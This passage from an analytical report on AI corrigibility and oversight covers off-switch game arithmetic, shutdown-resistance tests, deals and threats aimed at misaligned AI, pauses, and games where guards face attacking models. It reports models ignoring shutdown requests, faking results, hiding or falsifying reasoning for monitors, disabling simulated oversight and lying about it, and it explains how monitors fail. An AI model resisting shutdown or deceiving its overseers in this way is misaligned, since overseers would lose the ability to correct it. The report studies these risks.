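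Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, people who know whether the action is good for them will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot waits.

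A misaligned system that values the action at +10, regardless of how the action affects people, gets 10 by acting. If it waits, people will still stop it 40% of the time, so it expects only 6. Their judgment is of no use to it because they are judging the effect on people, which it doesn't care about. The game therefore suggests how to build a system that accepts oversight, but it gives people no way to control one that already has the wrong goal.

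The incentive to wait can disappear even in a well-meaning system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The last column of the table shows what happens if people make the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if people never err | Wait, if people err 10% of the time |
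| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

At 95% confidence, the robot already does slightly better by ignoring fallible people. A growing capability gap strengthens the case for ignoring them, because the system becomes surer of its plans while people become worse at judging them. The system might be right to go ahead, but its overseers would have trouble telling it apart from a misaligned system that also ignored them.

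### The corrigibility problem

The robot's uncertainty also has to extend to whether its goal is the right one. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and plan to complain if it does anything alarming. The system may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and may study the question carefully, but it would still resist attempts to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

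Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' corrections, even though most goals give it a reason to resist them. For a system with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. It shuts down when people press the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get people to press it.
4. Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
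5. Otherwise, it does its job.

It is hard to design a capable planner that neither prevents its shutdown nor seeks it. Suppose a system expects 100 points from its job if nobody presses its shutdown button and 10 points for shutting down if somebody does, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will. If the system leaves the button alone, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 points. If it can give up 5 points' worth of work to make sure that nobody presses the button, it expects 95, so it chooses to prevent its shutdown.

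Raising the shutdown award to 200 creates the opposite problem. The system now expects 120 points if it leaves the button alone and 200 if it gets somebody to press it. The easiest way to get it pressed might be to do something frightening.

An award of exactly 100 removes both incentives, because the system does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Researchers call this utility indifference. But an indifferent system also has no reason to maintain the button. If a wire came loose and the work of fixing it would lose the system one point, the system would leave it loose. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to repair its safety measures, or at least report the fault.

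Designers could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think the system would still have the motive to do these things and would look for harmful actions that the penalties didn't cover. They found no proposal that met all five requirements.

### Attempts to solve it

One approach is to rank a system's goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) puts deferring to people first, then keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the system's task. The weights are so unequal that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that a system with exactly these goals defers in a one-round version of the off-switch game. Nayebi also proves a limit on the chance of failure over longer periods and for systems that create other systems.

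That limit depends on how accurately the system has learned the goals. A system that learned a subtly wrong version of "defer to people" might behave well in training and badly in new situations. Nayebi accepts that developers still have to train on enough of the right data and get the goals to carry over to such situations. A failure to carry over is also the main way people expect misaligned systems to arise, so the proof moves the difficulty into training without removing it.

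The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a system with preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. Shutdown makes a run shorter, so such a system would have no preference for avoiding it. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid games, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this wastes a lot of ability. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. An agent trained to be neutral about game length chooses each length half the time and averages about 50.

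*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also objects that Thornley's system treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It offers a way to convert any goal into a corrigible version, which meets four of the five requirements and needs an extension to meet the one about new systems.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the literature suggests. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible is about to happen, and a system that cared about people even a little would take it seriously. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when asked. This is a good reply to the claim that every imperfectly aligned system would resist its overseers to the end, but it doesn't help with a system that has no concern for people, or one that thinks people are mistaken about the danger.

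Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, is also more hopeful. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that training that rewards deference could make corrigibility self-correcting, so a nearly corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible. The paper finds no result that settles whether this is right, and still counts building a system that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

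Current models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests partway through recorded tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Some models confirmed the signature but kept working, saying they wanted to finish the job.

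On the second set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied with shutdown requests when it could check a signature, but failed to comply 23% of the time when it couldn't. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. A system that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so corrigibility also requires a reliable way to verify who is asking.

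These tests measure how models behave when they have a programming task to finish and little to gain by resisting. A misaligned system with a real chance of escaping human control would have far more to gain.

### Offers

People could try to make cooperation the better choice for a system whose goals they can't change. This can work only if they have something the system wants but can't simply take, and the system believes they will hand it over.

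Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering deals to misaligned systems that are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In its 2028 example, an AI company has automated its software engineering and is about to train a much stronger model, but its safety team can't tell whether the current model is secretly working against the company. The company could promise to pay the current model for admitting its misalignment and helping to guard against its successors.

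Suppose a takeover attempt would succeed with probability t and bring the system a benefit V, and that a failed attempt would bring it nothing. People offer it a payment D, and it thinks they will keep their promise with probability k. It does better by accepting if

k × D > t × V

People can't offer a system more than everything it could seize, so D is at most V. Once t is larger than k, no offer is good enough. Doubt about whether people will deliver what they offer therefore increases the offer needed at first and eventually makes a deal impossible.

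| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest offer the system accepts, if it trusts people 50% | Value of a takeover attempt, if failure costs the system as much as success gains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% of V | −98% of V |
| 10% | 20% of V | −80% of V |
| 50% | All of V | 0 |
| 90% | None is large enough | +80% of V |

A small offer can work on a weak system even if the system only half trusts it. But systems have good reason to distrust offers from people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that they struggle to judge what people tell them, because people control so much of their situation. A company that regularly deceives its models in tests also gives them evidence that its offers are fake. The research group Forethought wrote *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* to help companies make offers that models can believe.

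*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats credibility as easier to fix than earlier writers did, but identifies other obstacles. Its author is less than 80% confident that a large and recognisable range of mutually beneficial deals will exist, and thinks people underrate the risks of dealing with a misaligned AI.

In a deal with a misaligned AI, it matters who delivers first. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour a deal it made when it was weaker. If that is right, people should never help a system now in return for good treatment later. A deal in which the system confesses now and people reward it later avoids this problem, because only the people have to keep a promise.

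A growing gap affects the three conditions differently. It could make promises more credible, since a more capable system would be better at judging whether people mean them. It makes people's goods less valuable, because the system could produce more for itself. And it removes the third condition, that the system can't take what it wants. So offers work best while the gap is small, and are mainly useful for getting help before it grows.

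### Threats

Deterrence has the same weakness. A threat to delete a system after a failed takeover lowers the value of trying, as the last column of the table shows, but only in proportion to the chance that the attempt fails. A penalty that strongly deters a system with a 10% chance of success does little to deter one with a 90% chance.

People could try to deter the system with a threat they could still carry out after it has won, such as destroying the power grid it needs. Gruetzemacher hopes that milder containment measures would deter a system. Either kind of threat works only if the system believes people would carry it out, and it might doubt that they would destroy their own electricity supply. The system must also be unable to disable the threat first, so if the capability gap is large, deterrence again depends on the contest of ability it was meant to avoid.

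### Not building the system

Yudkowsky and Soares think people have only one lever against superintelligence, which is not to build it. In their view, nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, it would get past any shutdown mechanism, and it would not need to bargain. Before it exists, the people who want to stop it face only companies and governments run by other humans.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing more advanced AI. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country refused to comply and diplomacy failed, they would have other governments use sabotage or even air strikes to stop it.

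The case for treating prevention as the only lever depends on the claim that a capability gap reachable in the real world defeats every other lever. If another lever still works at that gap, prevention is one option among several. But prevention works whether or not the claim is true, so people can use it without settling that dispute first.

### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he argued that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and rules for pacing the most advanced models. Under the pacing rules, companies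 couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

The limit on AI improving AI would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company couldn't use it to develop the next one. In the earlier example, an AI speeds up its own development and doubles in capability eight times in just under a year. A 60-day wait after each of the first seven doublings would extend that to just over two years, assuming nothing improved during the waits.

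During a waiting period, researchers would keep using the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

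Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day delay per model generation, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when they ought to stop. He assumes six more generations of models before people lose control, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 extra days, and considers even that figure generous.

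Besides adding to the total delay, waiting would give evaluators 60 days to examine each model before it could influence its successor. A misaligned model might do its most lasting damage through that influence. The value of this review depends on whether evaluators can detect a hidden goal in that time. If they can't, the wait only postpones the problem.

### States that deter one another

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies on rivalry between states. If one state came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and attacks on datacentres if necessary. A government that expected this would have less reason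 to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The threat to attack a rival's AI project is aimed at governments, so it can work without anyone outwitting a superintelligence. But rivals have to notice the project, decide to attack it and succeed, all before the system is finished. If each step has a 70% chance, they stop the project only about 34% of the time, and a government might accept those odds. Nuclear retaliation doesn't have this deadline, because it can come after the attack it is meant to deter. A state could also start a war because it wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence.

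### Verification, rivals and cost

Any agreement to stop or slow AI development requires a way to catch cheats. The largest training projects are fairly easy to find, since they need huge datacentres and chips that few factories can make. Finding them becomes harder as methods improve and projects need fewer chips. If a project needed 100,000 chips today and the requirement halved every year, it would need about 98 after ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a very low limit on chips, which would be very intrusive to enforce because even small projects would have to be found.

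Waiting periods need a different kind of check, because the models are already inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that companies file a hash of each new version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model, so a company couldn't later pass off a newer version as one that had finished its wait. The auditor would still need a way to detect any version the company used without filing its hash.

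If one company pauses, its rivals may also carry on. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead stopped and its rivals continued at the same speed, the world would reach the same point about three months later. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

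Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and supports a proposal for companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Raising awareness matters more to the outcome, because one company stopping would gain little time. But a leading company that gave up its position because of the danger might persuade governments to restrain everyone else, though nobody knows how likely that is.

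The last objection is that people would lose a great deal if the danger turned out to be overstated. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and AI might bring many such cures sooner. If AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would lead to a million deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people at risk, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. A century-long ban would lead to 100 million such deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance by more than 1.25 percentage points.

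Even someone who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated could support a short pause if it reduced the danger at all. But a pause might not reduce it. If careful companies paused and a careless one took the lead, people could lose the cures and face a greater risk.

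## What each side would count as evidence

Whether a pause is worth its downsides depends partly on how likely the other levers are to fail, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. Engels and colleagues, whose Elo formula and counting game appear earlier in this report, have come closest. They also had language models play four games that resemble oversight more than the counting game does. In each, an attacker tries to get past a guard, and the results suggest how often the guard would win at a given capability gap.

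### Four games of attack and guard

In Mafia, a party game, one of six players is secretly the Mafia and eliminates another player each night. The other five, the guards, discuss their suspicions each day and vote to eliminate someone. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and the guard is a judge who has to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a malicious flaw in a working program, and the guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the attacker plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped.

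Engels and colleagues rated each model as an attacker and as a guard, and compared both ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill in each role to rise with general ability between two plateaus, as in the counting game. The slope of that rise is the number of rating points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability. If an attacker's slope is 1 and a guard's is 0.5, every 100 points that both gain in general ability put the attacker another 50 points ahead.

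| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's projected success at a gap of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard (attackers gain almost nothing) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard (attackers gain almost nothing) | 9.4% |

A general gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The guard's success rates fall further against stronger systems. The success rate is much higher in Debate than in the other three games, but a judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the guards there showed some skill, though they would still lose most of the time.

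Engels and colleagues projected these rates from lines they fitted to the results. The rates are for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a guard and an attacker with the same general rating are evenly matched, and both slopes are 1. A guard facing an attacker 400 points ahead wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200, the guard has a 24% chance at each step but only a 6% chance of winning both. If the game instead favours guards by 400 points, the chance of success is 50% with one step and 58% with two. In this example, the chain helps only when the game favours the guard. The rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

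They also assume that neither the attackers' rating nor the guards' ever levels off, which is the point in dispute. If attackers stop improving while guards still win reliably, a bigger gap does no further harm, and people who trust coarse levers are right about that game. If the guards' chance of winning keeps falling as the gap grows, the pessimists are right about it.

Wargames doesn't clearly support either side. Its attackers gained almost nothing from general ability, which looks like a plateau, but the plateau was too high to protect the guard, whose projected success rate was the lowest of the four. The plateau may not be real, because the models all used similar strategies and the narrator might not have recognised a better plan.

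In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did, which should worry overseers. But stronger attackers were only more likely to write a flaw that worked, and were no better at hiding one that did. Their advantage should stop growing once every attacker can write a working flaw.

All four games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the attackers to misbehave, and a model that pretends to escape in a story may be unable to carry out its plan. Engels and colleagues think the most important next step is to use more realistic settings.

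### Later experiments with unequal overseers

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four games, but later experiments have paired strong and weak models in other ways. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether other models had faked the results of their work. Half the cases were deceptive, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. As the models being judged grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% to 62–71%, the kind of decline pessimists would predict.

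Another method in the same experiment stayed between 91% and 96% accurate. Here, a language model answers only small factual questions, and a program applies logical rules to reach the verdict. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a trip for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. A judge might notice that the total is within budget and miss the wrong date. The program compares the two dates and rejects the booking, however persuasively the agent explains it.

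The accuracy was that high on only one of three sets of tasks, so the result is limited evidence for the plateau that people who trust coarse levers hope for. On everyday errands such as booking travel and ordering food, accuracy ranged from 64% to 82% and was lowest for the 72-billion-parameter model. Most of the remaining errors came from the language models that turned people's wishes into rules and picked out the facts. The agents also weren't trying to get around the checker.

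*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on mathematics problems. Cheating was harder to detect in stronger models, and replacing a 14-billion-parameter monitor with a 72-billion-parameter one helped only a little. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises earlier work in which strong models behaved as their weaker supervisors expected but misbehaved where the supervisors couldn't check, a problem that worsened as the capability gap between them grew.

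A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acting as safety monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score, which a 20-line program achieved. The more capable models did no better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link between capability and performance. Models scored almost 100% once told what to compare. This is encouraging for overseers because a monitor's instructions are much easier to improve than its intelligence.

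Results on debate are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped smaller models judge the answers of stronger ones in code and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference even though the human judges weren't experts and faced one of the largest capability gaps. If that result holds up, experiments with weak AI guards may underestimate what people can do at the same gap.

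### What the evidence of 2026 says about today's gaps

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at a level that would let them escape. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Agents also lost track of long tasks, although the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

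This assessment suggests that existing levers had some margin early in the year, but it doesn't measure how much. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine how today's abilities would develop into a risk of losing control. They also warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability might not show up in a test.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. The ratings are based on whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to the real world.

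Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is small. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with six assessments for it and one against, but most of the experiments prompted or strongly guided the models to deceive. The two studies of replication give conflicting evidence. The evidence leans against situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, but Uuk and colleagues say a more generous rater could reverse that judgment.

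The ratings depend a lot on how strict the rater is. A strict rater would call the evidence for most of the properties speculative, while a generous one might call deception and the ability to act independently highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, and the studies cover only systems released up to mid-2025. The review therefore gives little support to confident claims about today's systems in either direction.

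In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources had told the news site Axios that the two companies' most advanced internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

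This is the strongest recent evidence for the pessimists because the gap was still modest. According to Mills, the internal models don't yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, though one of them produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If people already struggle to contain such systems, some levers fail well before superintelligence. Hidden reasoning also makes problems harder to notice, and a growing gap was likely to weaken that step first.

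But the sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't describe the tests or identify the safeguards that failed. The companies also kept at least one coarse lever, since they could still decide not to release the models. That lever is only partial because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, the company uses its models too, so keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

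### Tests that should change minds

Some writers have named the evidence they want. Engels and colleagues want oversight games in realistic settings. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, say a crucial question is whether different safety techniques fail under the same conditions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, want pessimists to make testable predictions about systems that exist before superintelligence. The other tests in the table follow from the two sides' premises, though neither side has necessarily agreed to them.

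| Test | Result that should move pessimists | Result that should move people who trust coarse levers | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the returns to intelligence in hacking, persuasion and planning | Attackers level off while overseers still win reliably | Attackers keep gaining well past the best humans | Inferred |
| Let much stronger testers attack independent approval gates | The gates hold as the testers' lead grows | Testers get past well-built gates | Inferred |
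| Check whether safeguards fail together | Failures stay independent as the gap grows | One weakness defeats many safeguards | Named by Dung and Mai |
| Attack formally verified systems | Attackers rarely find a way round the proof | Attackers regularly find one | Inferred |
| Repeat the oversight games in realistic settings | The guard's success rate levels off near 100% | The rate keeps falling | Named by Engels and colleagues |
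| Record predictions about earlier systems and check them | The predicted failures don't appear | The predicted failures appear | Named by Barnett and colleagues |

Results so far on the returns to intelligence differ by task. General ability helped attackers in Backdoor Code but hardly at all in Wargames, and in the persuasion experiments the AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when it was limited to human speed and length. A useful test would measure several generations of models on the same task, since results from a single generation can't show whether the returns are levelling off. It would also use real obstacles instead of a narrator.

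Approval gates have had less testing, and Luuk's simulation only assumed that they hold. A real test would put people and hardware in charge of a harmless approval, let AI testers of increasing strength try to obtain it, and record how often they succeed. If well-built gates hold equally well against the weakest and strongest testers, the universal exploitability premise looks much less likely for that kind of gate.

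Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see which weaknesses the techniques share. Three of the cheapest techniques, all based on training a model with feedback or weaker supervision, share almost every weakness. Extreme or sudden gains in AI capability could make at least four of the seven techniques fail. This supports the pessimists' view, because a growing capability gap could then weaken several protections at once.

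Dung and Mai found that two of the techniques, having AI systems debate in front of a judge and altering a model's internal workings, largely make up for each other's weaknesses. Only one of the seven conditions clearly defeats both, and it occurs when a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai, however, rely on their own judgment and call their analysis exploratory. They also studied ways of giving AI systems the right goals. Power switches and licences, which they did not study, may fail for different reasons. Testers could measure shared failures directly by running two safeguards through the same 1,000 tests. If each fails 100 times and the failures are independent, both should fail together in about ten tests. If both fail in 80, they almost certainly share a weakness.

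Verified systems also still need a serious test. Zhou and colleagues showed that a logical check can stay accurate as agents grow, but a serious test would reward attackers for getting past it. It should let them target the hardware, the people and the written rules as well as the code, because an attack on the code alone would mostly test mathematics that nobody disputes.

Tests that people can run safely are better at discrediting a lever than at vindicating it, because a lever that fails at a small capability gap will probably fail at larger ones too, while one that holds may still fail as the gap grows. But people can repair a lever after it fails, so a single failure is evidence only against that design. It becomes evidence against levers in general only if the repaired versions keep failing.

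### Small gaps and large ones

Anyone predicting how a lever will perform against a superintelligence has to extrapolate from existing systems. In the earlier table of Elo ratings, the guard's chances with and without a ceiling were identical up to a gap of 400 points and then diverged. No number of tests at smaller gaps could have told the two apart.

Uuk and colleagues add that future systems may be built differently from today's language models. A language model deceives by writing something false, while a planning system might withhold data or change its surroundings. Existing studies also test each property separately, but abilities can reinforce one another. For example, a system that recognises tests is better at deception.

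Researchers can observe how oversight changes over a wide capability gap without building a superintelligence, by weakening the overseer instead of strengthening the system. Zhou and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter judge examine a 72-billion-parameter agent, and the chess games at odds match people against a far stronger engine.

But a small language model is a poor substitute for a government or a laboratory. It has no colleagues and no control over a building, and it may reason less well than the people it represents. A strong model facing a weak judge is also a system that people can still understand fairly well. It won't use methods nobody has thought of, which pessimists fear most from a superintelligence.

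### Twenty successful shutdown drills

Drills are the most obvious way to test a power switch. An optimist might expect a system to pass 99% of them, while a pessimist might expect it to pass 97% and still think it is very dangerous. If the system recognises 94% of drills and behaves well in those, but defeats half of the shutdowns it takes to be real, it passes 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 97% of drills.

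The system then passes 20 drills in a row. The chance of this is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if the optimist is right and 0.97²⁰, or 54%, if the pessimist is. Someone who began with even odds should now give the optimist's view a probability of

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.54) ≈ 60%

Twenty perfect drills have raised their estimate by only ten percentage points. To reach 95%, they would need about 145 passes in a row. If one of the 20 drills had failed instead, their estimate would have fallen to about 33%.

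The two views differ much more about real shutdowns. Engels and colleagues suggest describing a repeated risk by its half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. If a failure is permanent, the half-life is 69 shutdowns when real shutdowns succeed 99% of the time, and one shutdown when they succeed half the time.

Testers could also easily mistake the effect of using different drills for evidence favouring one view over the other. In the tests of seven models described earlier, the failure rates on two sets of programming tasks differed by almost three percentage points, more than the two points separating the optimist from the pessimist. Testers would have to keep the drills very similar, which would make them easier for a system to recognise.

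If both views predict the same pass rate for shutdown drills at today's capability gap, even a thousand passes won't change the odds between them. Suppose the views differ only about a much more capable system, which the optimist expects to shut down 99% of the time and the pessimist 1%. If the two views started out equally likely, one successful shutdown of that system would raise the probability that the optimist is right from 50% to 99%. That test would be far more informative than any number of drills today, but if the pessimist is right, the shutdown will almost certainly fail, and people may not be able to recover.

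### Whether the pessimistic view is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they think pessimists use this difficulty to protect their theory. They argue that nobody can disprove a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They also say that pessimists failed to foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then declared the result compatible with their theory.

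Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that training gives AI systems alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares support that claim with examples of models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human. This is a reasonable objection to the word "alien", but it is less relevant to oversight levers, because people would need to stop a system that was blackmailing them whether or not its motives were human.

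Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is a fair warning against treating good behaviour as a sign of bad intentions. But it fails for models that behave differently when they recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues report some do. Safe cookies would be much less reassuring from a coworker known to bring them only when somebody was checking.

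Pessimists reply that the decisive test comes only once. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI can kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second, on the first try. A theory about the second period can be true even if nobody could survive the experiment that confirms it.

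Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between before and after will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage. During that stage, people could survive a lever's failure and fix the lever. As evidence, they say that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, found problems and corrected them.

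How much this helps depends on how quickly systems pass through the middle stage and whether their problems show up during it. A misaligned system that expects to become stronger has a reason to wait. Still, the disagreement is partly testable. Barnett and colleagues' position becomes stronger if the gap widens gradually and new failures resemble earlier, smaller ones. A jump in capabilities, or the sudden failure of a safeguard that worked on the previous generation, would strengthen the pessimists' position.

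During the Second World War, physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this, so they calculated the answer from what they knew about nuclear reactions and heat loss. Engels and colleagues retell a story, which they call apocryphal, that Arthur Compton supported the nuclear test because his group put the chance of ignition below 3 in 100,000. They call the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the Compton constant, and hope that better oversight experiments will let people estimate it.

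The physicists had a well-tested theory that connected small experiments to the large explosion. No comparable theory connects today's oversight games to a superintelligence, which is one reason estimates of the Compton constant vary so much. According to Engels and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Amodei has put it at about 10–20%, and Hinton thinks losing control is the default outcome.

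A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects to its insistence on empirical evidence. The objection has some merit, since an argument can be sound before anyone runs an experiment. Multiplying a lever's success rates, for instance, doesn't require one. But logic alone can't establish the numbers that claim C depends on, such as how far ahead a real system will get and how large a lead each lever can withstand.

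The optimistic view can also become unfalsifiable if its holders blame every failed lever on bad design. Both sides could avoid this by committing to predictions. A pessimist could name the measured gap at which they expect well-built approval gates to begin failing, and accept that they were wrong about those gates if the gates still hold at twice that gap. Someone who trusts coarse levers could say how many times a repaired gate would have to fail in testing before they stopped relying on gates of that kind.
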